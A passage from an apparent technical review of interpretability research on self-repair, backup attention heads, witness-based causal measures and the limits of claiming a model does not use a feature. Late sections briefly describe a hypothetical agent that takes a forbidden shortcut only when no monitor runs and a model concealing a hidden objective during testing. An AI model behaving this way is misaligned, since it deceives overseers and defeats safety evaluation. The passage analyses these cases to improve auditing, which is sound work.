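Nobody has a list of known backups for other models, so the researchers used a less direct test on eight of them, with up to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to continue a random series of words when it appeared a second time. The researchers took the four heads that most clearly performed this copying as the main set. They removed these four together with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, then compared the damage with that from removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

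In all eight models, removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing random heads, between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much. But random heads are a weak baseline. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.7 for conditional co-ablation and 6.9 for the intact-model method, which ignores backups and had scored only 0.665 on GPT-2. The experiment shows that conditional co-ablation can find important heads in other models, but not that it finds them better than the intact-model method.

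Gong and colleagues also measured how much each head in GPT-2 contributes to the repair, by holding it at its original output after removing a main set. Heads with higher scores tended to contribute more in eleven of twelve combinations of main set and prompt format, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The evidence for conditional co-ablation still comes mainly from the name task.

### Holding the backups still

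McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the component responsible for an output is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. They suggested using Halpern's theory of actual causation to answer this, and Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) take up the suggestion in *Slaying the Hydra*.

The main heads and backups resemble Suzy and Billy when Suzy's rock arrives first, where the witness is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. In the network, the witnesses are components downstream of the ones under test. The experimenter holds them at the values they had in the normal run, so that they cannot compensate. For a group of components M and a group of witnesses W, the effect is

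effect of M = (normal output) − (output with M replaced and W held at its normal values)

Gong and colleagues ran a test of this kind, although they used it to confirm that the backups carry out the repair. With the main heads already gone, they held the eight backups at their original outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Together with their other removals, this gives four answers to the question of how much a group of heads matters:

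| Intervention | Fall in margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the main heads | 0.28 | Dependence on the main heads |
| Remove the backups | 0.30 | Dependence on the backups |
| Remove the backups after the main heads are gone | 1.02 | Reserve held by the backups |
| Remove the main heads, hold the backups still | 0.85 | Contribution of the main heads |

The last figure is still well below the 2.52 that the main heads add directly, because the other heads remain free to compensate.

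Vaidyanathan and colleagues seldom know in advance which components to hold, so they average over many randomly chosen groups, as Urbaniak and colleagues did for the bank that never checked Alice's credit. They call the average a witness-integrated set effect. On the name task, they replaced activations with values from a sentence in which a third name takes the place of the second "John":

| Group | Effect without witnesses | Effect with witnesses |
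|---|---|---|
| Main heads | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, the backups appear five times as important as the heads they back up. With witnesses, the heads they back up rank higher, which matches the order of the direct contributions. Of the methods discussed here, using witnesses comes closest to measuring *contribution*. The backups' score of 0.60 is also reasonable, since they already add something in the intact model.

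#### When a witness doesn't help

Holding a backup's activation fixed helps only if removing the main component would otherwise change that activation. In the toy model above, b is 1 whether or not m is present. If we hold b at 1 and remove m, the output is still 1, so the witness makes no difference.

McGrath and colleagues use a different toy model, in which the backup produces nothing until the main component fails:

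output = m + b, where b = 0 if m is present and 1 if it is gone

Here, removing m while holding b at 0 lowers the output to 0, so m is a cause by itself and b is not part of any cause. In the first model, m and b are a cause only together. But the two models give the same output for every combination of removals, so conditional co-ablation gives b the same score in both. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a component that was already active from one that was silent.

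Describing the first model in finer detail would solve the problem. If the product (1 − m) × b counts as a separate component, its value is 0 in the intact model, and holding it at 0 makes m a cause. Whether witnesses reveal the role of m therefore depends on which parts of the network the experimenter can hold fixed. GPT-2's backups fall between the two models because they contribute 0.57 before the removal and about three times as much after it.

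### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also present JuntaLearner, which searches for a circuit without starting from a main set. Each attention head has a trainable score that determines how likely the method is to select it. At every step, the method selects several groups of heads, replaces their activations and measures how far the right answer's lead falls. It then raises the scores of heads that tend to appear in groups whose replacement is damaging.

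The groups shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2. A large group may contain both a main head and its backup, so it can reveal an effect that neither has alone. Smaller groups then help show which members matter. At the end, the method ranks all the heads and uses the top-ranked ones as the circuit. An optional setting holds half or all of the downstream heads fixed as witnesses.

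The researchers tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B with five tasks, including the name task, two-digit addition and subject-verb agreement. They used three measures:

- *Kill* is the damage from replacing the circuit's activations, as a share of the damage from replacing those of every head.
- *Faithfulness* is the share of performance that remains when every head outside the circuit has replaced activations.
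- *Net* is kill minus the average damage to other tasks, so it penalizes heads that many tasks share.

Each average below gives extra weight to small circuits:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact one-at-a-time replacement | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

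With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs about as well as testing heads one at a time. The top row looks better partly because the researchers chose its settings from many runs using the same measures the table reports. Speed is a clearer advantage on large models. On Llama, training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact replacement, because the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower.

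Searching over groups of heads, starting with large ones, gave better predicted results on all three measures and all three models than training on single heads throughout. Holding witnesses fixed helped much less, and the setting chosen for every model holds none of them fixed. Holding all of them fixed lowered all three measures on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved the net measure but lowered the other two.

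One likely reason is that the measures test something other than what a search with witnesses looks for. When the researchers compute kill, all the heads outside the circuit can compensate, so a good circuit has to include the backups. A search with witnesses credits the main heads with what they do while the backups are held fixed, so it is less likely to include the backups. Without witnesses, JuntaLearner looks for groups on which the output jointly depends, which is also what kill measures. Poor results on kill therefore don't show that searching with witnesses is a bad way to measure contribution.

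The witnesses also included only attention heads, so MLP layers could still respond to each intervention. In the Chinchilla model, MLP layers accounted for much of the compensation in later layers. None of the three measures tests contribution directly, so the main evidence that witnesses capture contribution is the reversed order of the two groups of heads in GPT-2.

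## Whether self-repair is a new response or an effect already present

When other components compensate for an ablated one, they may have started supporting the model's answer or stopped suppressing it. Suppose a component P adds 10 points to the answer's margin, but ablating P lowers the margin by only 3. An inactive backup component could have switched on and added 7 points. Or a later component, N, could have already been subtracting 7 points in response to P's signal and stopped when the signal disappeared.

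Of the two compensators, only N was active in the original answer. The silent backup added nothing, so under Halpern's modified definition it is not part of any cause. N lowered the answer's margin. Removing it from the intact model would raise the margin from 3 to 10 and leave the answer the same, so N is a but-for cause of the margin being 3, but not of the answer.

The witness test from the previous section can't distinguish the two cases, because removing P while holding the compensator at its normal output lowers the margin by 10 in both. Ablating only the compensator does distinguish them, since the margin rises if the compensator is N and stays the same if it is a silent backup.

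### Suppression, normalization and opposing neurons

The best understood component of N's kind is a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two that lower the right name's score in the two-name task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that it behaves similarly on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

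In the two-name task, removing the main heads leaves the two suppressing heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the margin before and after the ablation, and the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total increase.

When the main heads predict a name, the suppressors attend to it more and lower its score, while the backups attend to it less and so copy it less. Removing the main heads undoes this reduction, so the backups add support for the name that was not there before. The researchers did not identify the signal that causes the reduction, but the part of the main heads' output that directly encodes the predicted name made little difference to most backups.

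Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from another component. Before producing its scores, a transformer normalizes the sum of all contributions by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution counts for more. Suppose the right word scores 15, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes every other contribution 2% larger. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

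Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this estimate as rough because the share was so erratic on individual words that they limited it to between 0% and 100%.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that behave like N. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect, but different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in a Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the words studied. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

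One of their more speculative ideas does describe a new response. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may leave a signal that stops the others. If that head is removed, a later one would do the job instead. As evidence, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the input that the main heads normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. But heads with more basic functions, such as attending to the previous word, did not seem to have backups.

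### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation: the compensating parts already opposed the main signal. They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for just over half of the verdict.

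The researchers describe every intervention on a core neuron by how much of its true-or-false signal remains. Let a be the neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′)/(a − a′)

The dose is 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint between the two, and −1 for the partner's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one:

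| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Average over the data, say 4.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Value from another true statement, say 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from the partner | −1 | −1 |

Here, zero ablation reverses the signal at double strength on one statement and doubles it on the other, instead of removing it as the name suggests. Substituting averages usually comes closer to neutral, though for some pairs of statements the dose was as large as 5.1 in one direction or the other. Uncontrolled doses may therefore explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

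#### One neuron's line

The next step is to measure what a later unit, such as a neuron or one channel of an attention head, contributes at each dose. The contribution E is the fall in the verdict's margin when the unit's activation changes to its value on the partner statement. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, where the core's natural activations lie, the researchers fit a straight line:

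E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, *own* is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is the unit's response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

One Llama neuron, whose weights suppress the word "lie", has own = −0.015 and γ = −0.032, averaged over true and false statements. In the intact model it contributes −0.015 − 0.032 = −0.047, which lowers the margin by about 1%. With the core at neutral it contributes −0.015. In an ablation study, the difference of 0.032 would count as self-repair, even though the neuron still opposes the right verdict. The neuron supports the right verdict only at doses below about −0.47, where the core favors the wrong verdict and opposing the core therefore helps.

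A component that switches on after damage should contribute the same amount over a range of doses and then jump. To check for such a jump, the researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the units at ½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the unit's range.

This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight, since curves fitted the new points better. Each point is an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still look smooth.

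#### Which units follow the law

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units from their weights, looking for ones that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so no unit was selected for having responded to an ablation. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 followed the law (52 counterweights and 16 relays). To count as following it, a unit only needed a slope that reliably differed from zero. When one line is fitted to true and false statements together, two of the 68 lines explain less than 10% of the variation.

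"Counterweight" also covers more than it suggests, because it refers only to the slope. Whether a unit opposed the verdict in the intact model depends on own + γ. These four units all passed the test:

| Unit | Slope γ | Intact model | Core neutral | Core reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama neuron | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | 0.017 |
| Mistral neuron | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Mistral attention unit | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.385 |
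| Qwen neuron | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |

The first three are counterweights, but only the Llama neuron opposes the verdict in the intact model. The Mistral neuron has almost no effect in the intact model and supports the verdict once the core is neutral, as a silent backup would. The Mistral attention unit supports the verdict in the intact model, and supports it more strongly once the core is neutral. According to their fitted lines, 19 of the 52 counterweights support the verdict when the core is neutral, though most of these contributions are tiny.

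A straight line therefore doesn't show whether a unit helped cause the original output. In the Mistral neuron, the core's signal was canceling support from elsewhere, so the support was new even though the connection to the core was already present. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out components that have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

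#### GPT-2 and the role of normalization

The researchers repeated the test on the two-name task in GPT-2 small, with two of the three main heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. The suppressing head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, −0.886, which was seven times the next steepest. The other six were the third main head and five heads that the paper lists as backups.

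Gong and colleagues found that the backups together already help a little in the intact model, so a negative slope doesn't mean opposition here either.

Two more backups hardly responded. The last of the ten, the other suppressing head, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressor in layer 10. McDougall and colleagues had already found that the second suppressor often takes over when the first is ablated.

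Ahmad and colleagues audited one unit in each of three models and found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the unit's contribution. Normalization also can't turn opposition into support, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. This result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%, because they removed signals, which shrinks the sum, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink it. The audit therefore provides little evidence about ordinary deletion.

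The other results are also narrow. In the four larger models, they come from one true-or-false task, measured at a single word, and from units chosen because their weights relate to truth. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units.

### Repair through several channels

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied why compression can harm large models more than small ones. Using the two-name task, they ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the repair into three parts:

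contribution removed − margin lost = reduced suppression + change in other components + normalization

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 points of repair. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32, other components 0.51 and normalization the remaining 0.14. In the Pythia models, the division changed with size even when the damage was similar:

| Model | Contribution removed | Reduced suppression | Other components | Normalization | Margin lost |
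|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The two smaller models overcompensated and ended with a larger margin than before, while the largest model's margin fell by about two-thirds of the removed contribution. One reason is that the smallest model has more suppression to release. Its suppressors remove the equivalent of 25% of the normal margin, compared with 5% in the largest. The pattern was similar when Gupta and colleagues stored the retrieval heads' weights at low precision instead of ablating them. In that test, 55% of the damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest.

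The channels can also replace one another. In Pythia-1B, one head accounts for at least 90% of the extra help from attention heads. Holding this head at its normal output reduced the margin by only 0.10 points. Holding the suppressors as well reduced it by a further 0.94. Presumably the suppressors weakened when the backup head was held fixed, although they had not weakened when it was free to change. A figure such as 39% for copy suppression therefore describes one particular ablation and could change if another component were also held fixed.

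These numbers don't show how much of the repair was new. "Other components" means everything except the ablated heads and two suppressors, so it can include neurons that merely oppose the answer less than before.

In another, more direct test, Gupta and colleagues left the retrieval heads in place but removed their output from the input of selected later heads. The suppressors weakened, so they seem to respond to the retrieval heads directly. The backups, which had responded to the full ablation, hardly changed or helped slightly less, so they seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the network.

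This is hard to reconcile with one of Ahmad and colleagues' findings. In GPT-2 small, later heads responded more strongly if the weights that control their attention were better aligned with the core's output (rank correlation 0.82), which suggests a direct connection. However, the correlation is based on ten heads, and the two experiments used different models.

#### Recovery from damaged inputs

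Models can also recover from damage to the input, as well as to the network. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled parts of prompts and traced where the damage mattered. In early layers, restoring the normal activations had the largest effect at the damaged words. In later layers, it had the largest effect at the undamaged words, and finally at the position where the model gives its answer.

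Garg and Beck found the same pattern in small models trained only on undamaged number sequences. In one of these models, ablating up to all eight heads in a single layer hardly affected recovery on average, so recovery did not depend on a particular group of heads. They treat this recovery as related to repair after an ablation, but as a distinct problem. Some of it may involve no repair, since the rule behind a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 is still clear when a number is missing.

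The researchers tested whether the model's responses follow a straight line. They moved its internal state step by step from its normal value towards its value on the damaged prompt, and compared the answer's score with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close whether or not the model eventually recovered. At the full distance, the error was roughly six to eight times larger when the model failed to recover than when it recovered. A law that holds for moderate changes may therefore not hold when the damage is severe enough to prevent recovery.

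### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A good way to test whether compensation is new would be to study the single head that supplies most of it in Pythia-1B. Researchers could first ablate that head in the otherwise intact model to learn whether it supports the answer, opposes it or has no effect. They could then weaken the retrieval heads' signal in small steps and record that head's response on each prompt separately.

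If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the response should begin with the first small reduction and grow in proportion. If the head instead switches on after damage, its response should stay flat and then rise sharply, at a reduction whose size may differ between prompts. Repeating the steps while weakening only the direct connection would show whether the head responds to the retrieval heads or to other changes caused by the ablation. None of these studies combines all three measurements.

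### What minimal sufficient sets leave out

Whichever account is right, a minimal sufficient set can omit components that oppose the output. In the opening example, P adds 10 points and N subtracts 7. If the model gives its answer whenever the total is positive, and removed components contribute nothing, then {P} is sufficient. {P, N} is also sufficient but not minimal. The explanation {P} preserves the answer but raises the margin from 3 to 10, which makes the model look much more confident than it was.

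If the test is removal, a component that only ever lowers the margin can't belong to a minimal sufficient set, because removing it never lowers the margin. Under the every-value test, such a component, like N, may have to stay in the set, because N might subtract more than P adds if it isn't held fixed. Debt was in the minimal set of the small loan model for the same reason.

A part that opposes the output in the intact model can also come to support it. One neuron in Gemma lowers the margin on true statements by 1.42. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core's signal, the margin fell to 1.55, and the same neuron contributed 0.47 of that. An explanation of the original verdict could correctly omit this neuron, but the explanation would not show that the neuron would supply nearly a third of the margin after the reversal.

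## What it takes to show that a model does not use a feature

Someone who decides that a model ignores a feature because a short explanation omits it is relying on a four-step argument. On the screening document, where D alone or B and C together raise the flag, the argument about B would run:

1. {D} is sufficient for the flag.
2. {D} is minimal.
3. B is not in {D}.
4. Therefore, the model does not use B.

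The first three statements are true, but the conclusion is false, because removing B clears the flag on a document that has B and C but not D. Sufficiency guarantees the flag only while D stays in place. Minimality means D can't be dropped from the set, which gives no information about features outside the set. Requiring minimality also makes omissions more likely, because a search for a minimal set discards any feature that the others make redundant.

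The same argument applied to the other minimal set, {B, C}, implies that the model does not use D. Anyone who accepts both arguments must conclude that the model uses none of its four inputs.

The faulty step also appears in published definitions. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) defines a circuit, C, as a minimal set of components sufficient to reproduce a behavior, then states, "Components outside C do not causally contribute to that behavior." But in GPT-2, a circuit without the backup heads nearly matches the full model's margin on the two-name task, even though those heads directly support the right name.

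Anderson and colleagues also infer that a component is not on a causal path if replacing its activation has almost no effect. On the screening document, replacing D, B or C alone has no effect, so by this rule none of the three is on a causal path. Their own experiments intervene on whole layers, so fewer other components can compensate. The problem is more serious for anyone who applies the rule to single heads.

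Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name two assumptions that would help close the gap. The components under test must account for every causal route to the behavior, and the intervention must not activate a dormant parallel circuit. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating the paper's assumptions, though six discussed some of them. An audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section is unlikely to appear.

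### Four claims about non-use

"The model does not use this feature" can mean at least four things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Meaning | What it takes to show | True of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The feature is not in the set the method returned | One search | Yes, if the search returns {D} |
| Dispensable | Changing the feature alone leaves the output the same | One model run per alternative value | Yes |
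| Irrelevant here | No minimal sufficient set for this input contains the feature | A proof that covers every such set | No |
| Irrelevant throughout | The feature is irrelevant for every input in a stated domain | A proof that covers every input | No |

B fails the last two because {B, C} is a minimal sufficient set. E passes all four.

If the method used the every-value test, an omitted feature is dispensable, because the returned set guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. If it used a blank baseline, an omitted feature may not be dispensable. For example, the explanation {prize} for the blocked email omitted the link, although removing the link would have let the message through.

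Whether a circuit inside a network leaves out a connection can depend heavily on the analyst's settings. Mahale compared pairs of circuits for a single task, and half of the pairs shared no more than 4% of their connections. Few connections would be missing from all of those circuits, so a connection may be "not in the circuit" only because of the settings the analyst chose.

Showing that a model doesn't need a component also takes care. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested all 144 attention heads of a model and concluded that neither a positive nor a null result from removing one head is reliable without further checks. Researchers need to confirm that their code removes what they intend and compare the effect with matched controls on new data. They also need a continuous measure that has not reached its limit, because accuracy can miss an effect. If removing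 a head cuts the right answer's lead from 3.5 points to 0.5, for example, accuracy stays at 100%.

Even a well-controlled removal does not settle whether the component is irrelevant. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a small number of active features. They warn that redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable even when the model uses it. A more specific feature can also encode a general concept, so the feature labeled with that concept may be inactive even though the information is still present.

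Showing that a feature is irrelevant for one input requires a complete search. Darwiche and Hirth give an example in which an incomplete one misleads:

output = (X and Z) or (Y and not Z)

When X, Y and Z are all present, {X, Z} is a minimal sufficient set. So is {X, Y}, because X keeps the output the same if Z is present and Y does so if Z is absent. But some algorithms list only enough sets to reproduce the whole rule, and the two terms in the formula are enough for that. Such an algorithm may miss {X, Y}, and Y would then wrongly appear irrelevant.

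### Irrelevant on one input, decisive on another

A complete search on one input still doesn't show how the model treats other inputs. Suppose an AI agent takes a forbidden shortcut if one is available (A) and no monitor is running (not B):

takes shortcut = A and not B

In a test with no shortcut (feature A) and no monitor (feature B), the agent behaves well. Without a shortcut, it would behave well whether or not a monitor was running, so {A} is sufficient. {B} is not sufficient, because without a monitor the agent would misbehave if a shortcut were available. {A} is therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and B is irrelevant in this test. Any number of tests like this one would give the same result, even though B alone determines whether the agent takes a shortcut when one is available.

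#### What irrelevance throughout a domain requires

A feature is irrelevant throughout a domain exactly when changing it alone does not change the output for any input in the domain. The proof assumes that the features can take their values in any combination.

Suppose that changing F alone never changes the output. Take any input and any sufficient set S that contains F. Hold the rest of S fixed and change everything else, including F. Restoring F then gives all of S its original values, so the output must be the original one. Since restoring F doesn't affect the output, it was the original one before F was restored too. So S is sufficient without F, and no minimal sufficient set contains F.

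Suppose that changing F alone changes the output for some input. A set that leaves F free can't guarantee the output for that input, so every sufficient set for that input contains F. At least one minimal sufficient set exists, because fixing all the features guarantees the output. F belongs to that set, so F is relevant for at least one input in the domain.

An auditor who could test every input would only need to change one feature at a time, because those inputs already include the combinations in which a backup feature affects the output.

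This is why the domain has to include inputs that lack the usual cause. If it contains only documents with D, the flag always goes up and B never matters. In the full domain, B changes the outcome on four of the sixteen inputs, those with C but not D. Such inputs can be rare in practice. If one document in 10,000 lacks D and 90% of those contain C, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 9% chance of including at least one on which B matters.

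This requirement holds even when we know the causes of a particular output. In the screening network where D keeps the inner unit off, B is not part of any cause of the flag, but it would help cause a flag on another document that has B and C but not D.

Conversely, a feature can be irrelevant throughout the domain and still be a cause. In the hiring process with two reviewers, every applicant is rejected regardless of religion, but religion is a cause of the rejections under Halpern's definition. Showing that a feature is not only irrelevant but also doesn't contribute to the output requires evidence about the steps between input and output.

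The test of changing one feature alone can also fail if the domain excludes some combinations of values. If two features always have the same value, no allowed change affects only one of them. Both would then count as unused, even if the model relied on one.

#### The stronger claim can be easier to check

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove a closely related result for yes-or-no features: every feature is either necessary for at least one input or irrelevant for all inputs. A single output can have many minimal sufficient explanations, but they also prove that a model whose output varies has exactly one minimal set of features that is sufficient for all inputs at once. For the screening model, this set is {D, B, C}.

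For neural networks, the claim that a feature is irrelevant throughout the domain is stronger than the claim that it is irrelevant for one input, but easier to check in the worst case. Checking the stronger claim is coNP-complete, while checking the weaker one is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder. Two inputs that differ only in the feature and get different outputs are enough to refute irrelevance throughout the domain. Refuting irrelevance for one input requires finding a sufficient set that needs the feature, and confirming that the set is sufficient is itself hard. The gap is even more useful for decision trees, where irrelevance throughout the domain can be checked in polynomial time.

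The stronger claim is also more likely to be false. If so, it helps to know which inputs make it false. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) describes a formula for this. For B in the screening model, it starts with all documents that raise the flag and excludes those on which the flag stays up with or without B. What remains is

B and C and not D

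An auditor could use this formula to choose test documents. If nothing remained in this formula or in the matching one for documents without a flag, B would be irrelevant for every document. The method requires a logical formula for the model, which is rarely available for a large network.

#### A domain that is too wide

For features inside a network, a domain can also include too much. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose state is three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. The state is (2, 0, 1) on one prompt and (0, 0, 0) on another, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The third number causes the difference, because the output does not depend on the first number and the second is zero in both cases.

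An analyst copies a signal from the first prompt to the second, using a direction that mixes the first two numbers in the state. The second prompt's state becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output rises from 0 to 1. The copied signal appears to matter, but only because the intervention gave the second number a value it doesn't normally have. A domain should therefore include cases where the usual cause is missing, but not internal states that the network never reaches, unless the auditor also wants to cover tampering.

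### How many combinations a search has to cover

A backup may show up only after several other components are gone. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the number of groups to remove grows quickly. At the speed of the earlier conditional co-ablation test, about 47 evaluations per second, a full search would take:

| Heads removed together | Number of groups | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3 seconds |
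| 2 | 10,296 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 4 days |
| 5 | 481,008,528 | 4 months |

These figures cover one small model and one set of prompts. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2, so even a search limited to pairs of connections would have to cover about 528 million of them.

Testing every group of three heads would still not cover removing GPT-2's three main heads together with one of their backups, since that means removing four heads. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, because removing a single main head exposed the backups about as well as removing all three.

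Some redundancy is far greater. The fraud filter, for example, blocks a payment with at least 10 of 20 warning signs. If a payment has all 20, removing any group of up to 10 signs leaves it blocked. An auditor could test all 616,665 of these groups without seeing the decision change, although every sign belongs to some minimal sufficient set.

#### What sampling can certify

Random sampling does much better on this filter. Suppose the auditor keeps each of the other 19 signs with probability one half, then checks whether the sign of interest makes a difference. The sign makes a difference if exactly nine of the others remain, which happens 17.6% of the time. Testing 20 random groups would therefore reveal the sign's role about 98% of the time.

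But if a rule fires when any one of 21 features is present, a given feature matters only when the other 20 are absent. Random groups of this kind would reveal its role about once in a million trials. Sampling therefore works well when many features each contribute part of the result, but poorly when any one of many features is enough to produce it.

If an auditor tests n random groups and finds no effect with any of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such groups would show one. With 3,000 groups, the limit is 0.1%. This limit applies only to groups drawn the same way, and it does not show that the feature never matters. Bassan, Amir and Katz study a related quantity, the exact share of completions that preserve an output when some features are fixed. Computing it for a neural network is #P-complete, so auditors usually have to estimate it for large networks.

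Conditional removal, as in conditional co-ablation, needs far fewer runs. But a null result shows only that removing the component made no difference once one particular set had been removed, for the prompts and replacement values tested. The component could still compensate for the loss of a different set.

#### What proofs and bounds can certify

A proof can cover every input in a range. An auditor could adapt the method that Hadad and colleagues use to verify circuits, by connecting two copies of the full network and giving them inputs that differ only in the feature. A proof that the outputs never differ by more than a small tolerance would show that the feature has almost no effect anywhere in the range.

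Proving that a circuit works is a weaker result, because it shows only that the model can do without everything outside the circuit while the circuit is intact. A completely separate circuit may also work, as in the toy XOR network. Such proofs also usually cover only small changes, which would seldom remove the main evidence, so the proof could hold even if the model uses the feature once that evidence is gone.

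Trained networks rarely ignore a feature completely, so it is often more realistic to bound the feature's influence than to show that it has none. If changing the feature can never move the margin by more than 0.1, the change can't reverse any decision whose margin exceeds 0.1. Blocking sets give a different kind of bound, a minimum circuit size, which doesn't show which components the network could do without. A search limited to groups of three would also find no blocking set in the fraud filter, where the smallest has 11 members.

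### "Not needed on these inputs"

A limited claim is often true and useful. If Lisa, the college applicant from a rich hometown, asks whether the model would have admitted her without that advantage, "yes" is a complete answer. An engineer who wants to remove a component to save computing power may only need to know that the model performs as well without it on the intended inputs.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept limited claims of this sort. They consider behavioral tests adequate for narrow properties such as demographic bias and robustness within stated limits. They object when such tests are used to claim that something dangerous, such as a hidden objective, is absent, because a model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that has none.

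Stating a limited result as a general one can mislead readers. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This is a rough measure, because the researchers inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely.

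Joshi and colleagues distinguish between an average effect over many prompts and what would have happened on a particular prompt. An average effect of zero does not show that a model doesn't use a component, because the component might help on half the prompts and hurt on the other half. They regard claims about particular prompts as hard to verify. This is less of a problem for a single ablation, because anyone with the model's weights can run the same prompt again without the component. The difficult choices are what to put in its place and which other components to hold fixed.

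#### Wording for assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which evidence supports a series of claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how such an argument can lose its qualifications. DeepMind's case concerned whether a model could cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable", but the main claim in the diagram said "could not" and left out the restriction to severe harm. The reviewers also objected that the case attached some evidence directly to claims without explaining why it supported them. An argument would have the same gap if it placed an ablation with no effect directly under the claim "the model does not use this feature".

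For non-use, the wording should match the test:

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| One set that passed the every-value test | "With these features fixed, no change to the others within this range alters this output." |
| Removal of one feature at a time | "Removing this feature alone, with this replacement, did not change the output on these 1,000 inputs." |
| Conditional removal | "Removing this component made no difference after we had removed these three heads." |
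| 3,000 random groups with no effect | "We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of groups drawn this way would reveal an effect." |
| A proof over a domain | "For every input in this domain, changing this feature moves the score by at most 0.1." |

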